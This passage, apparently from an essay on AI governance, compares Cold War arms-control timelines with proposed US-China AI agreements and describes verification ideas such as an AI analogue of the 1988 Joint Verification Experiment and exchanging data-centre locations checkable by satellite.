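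The Cold War rivals also had much more time. They set up a hotline in 1963, agreed on their first limits on strategic weapons in 1972 and let inspectors onto missile sites in 1988. The channel of September 2026 is at best comparable to the hotline. Amodei thinks AI may be only a year or two from building its own successors, and even in Plan A, which allows more time than that, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029.

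Some steps towards verification can come before a treaty. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to see how well their instruments worked. This Joint Verification Experiment helped the governments agree on how to check an older treaty limiting such tests, and Brundage and Werner recommend it as a model for AI. In an AI version, each country could hide a training run in an agreed group of data centres and let the other's inspectors look for it. *The Closing Window* suggests an even easier first step, in which the two governments tell each other where their main AI data centres are. Each could check much of the other's list by satellite, and discovering that a large site was missing would be a useful warning before either country had given up anything.
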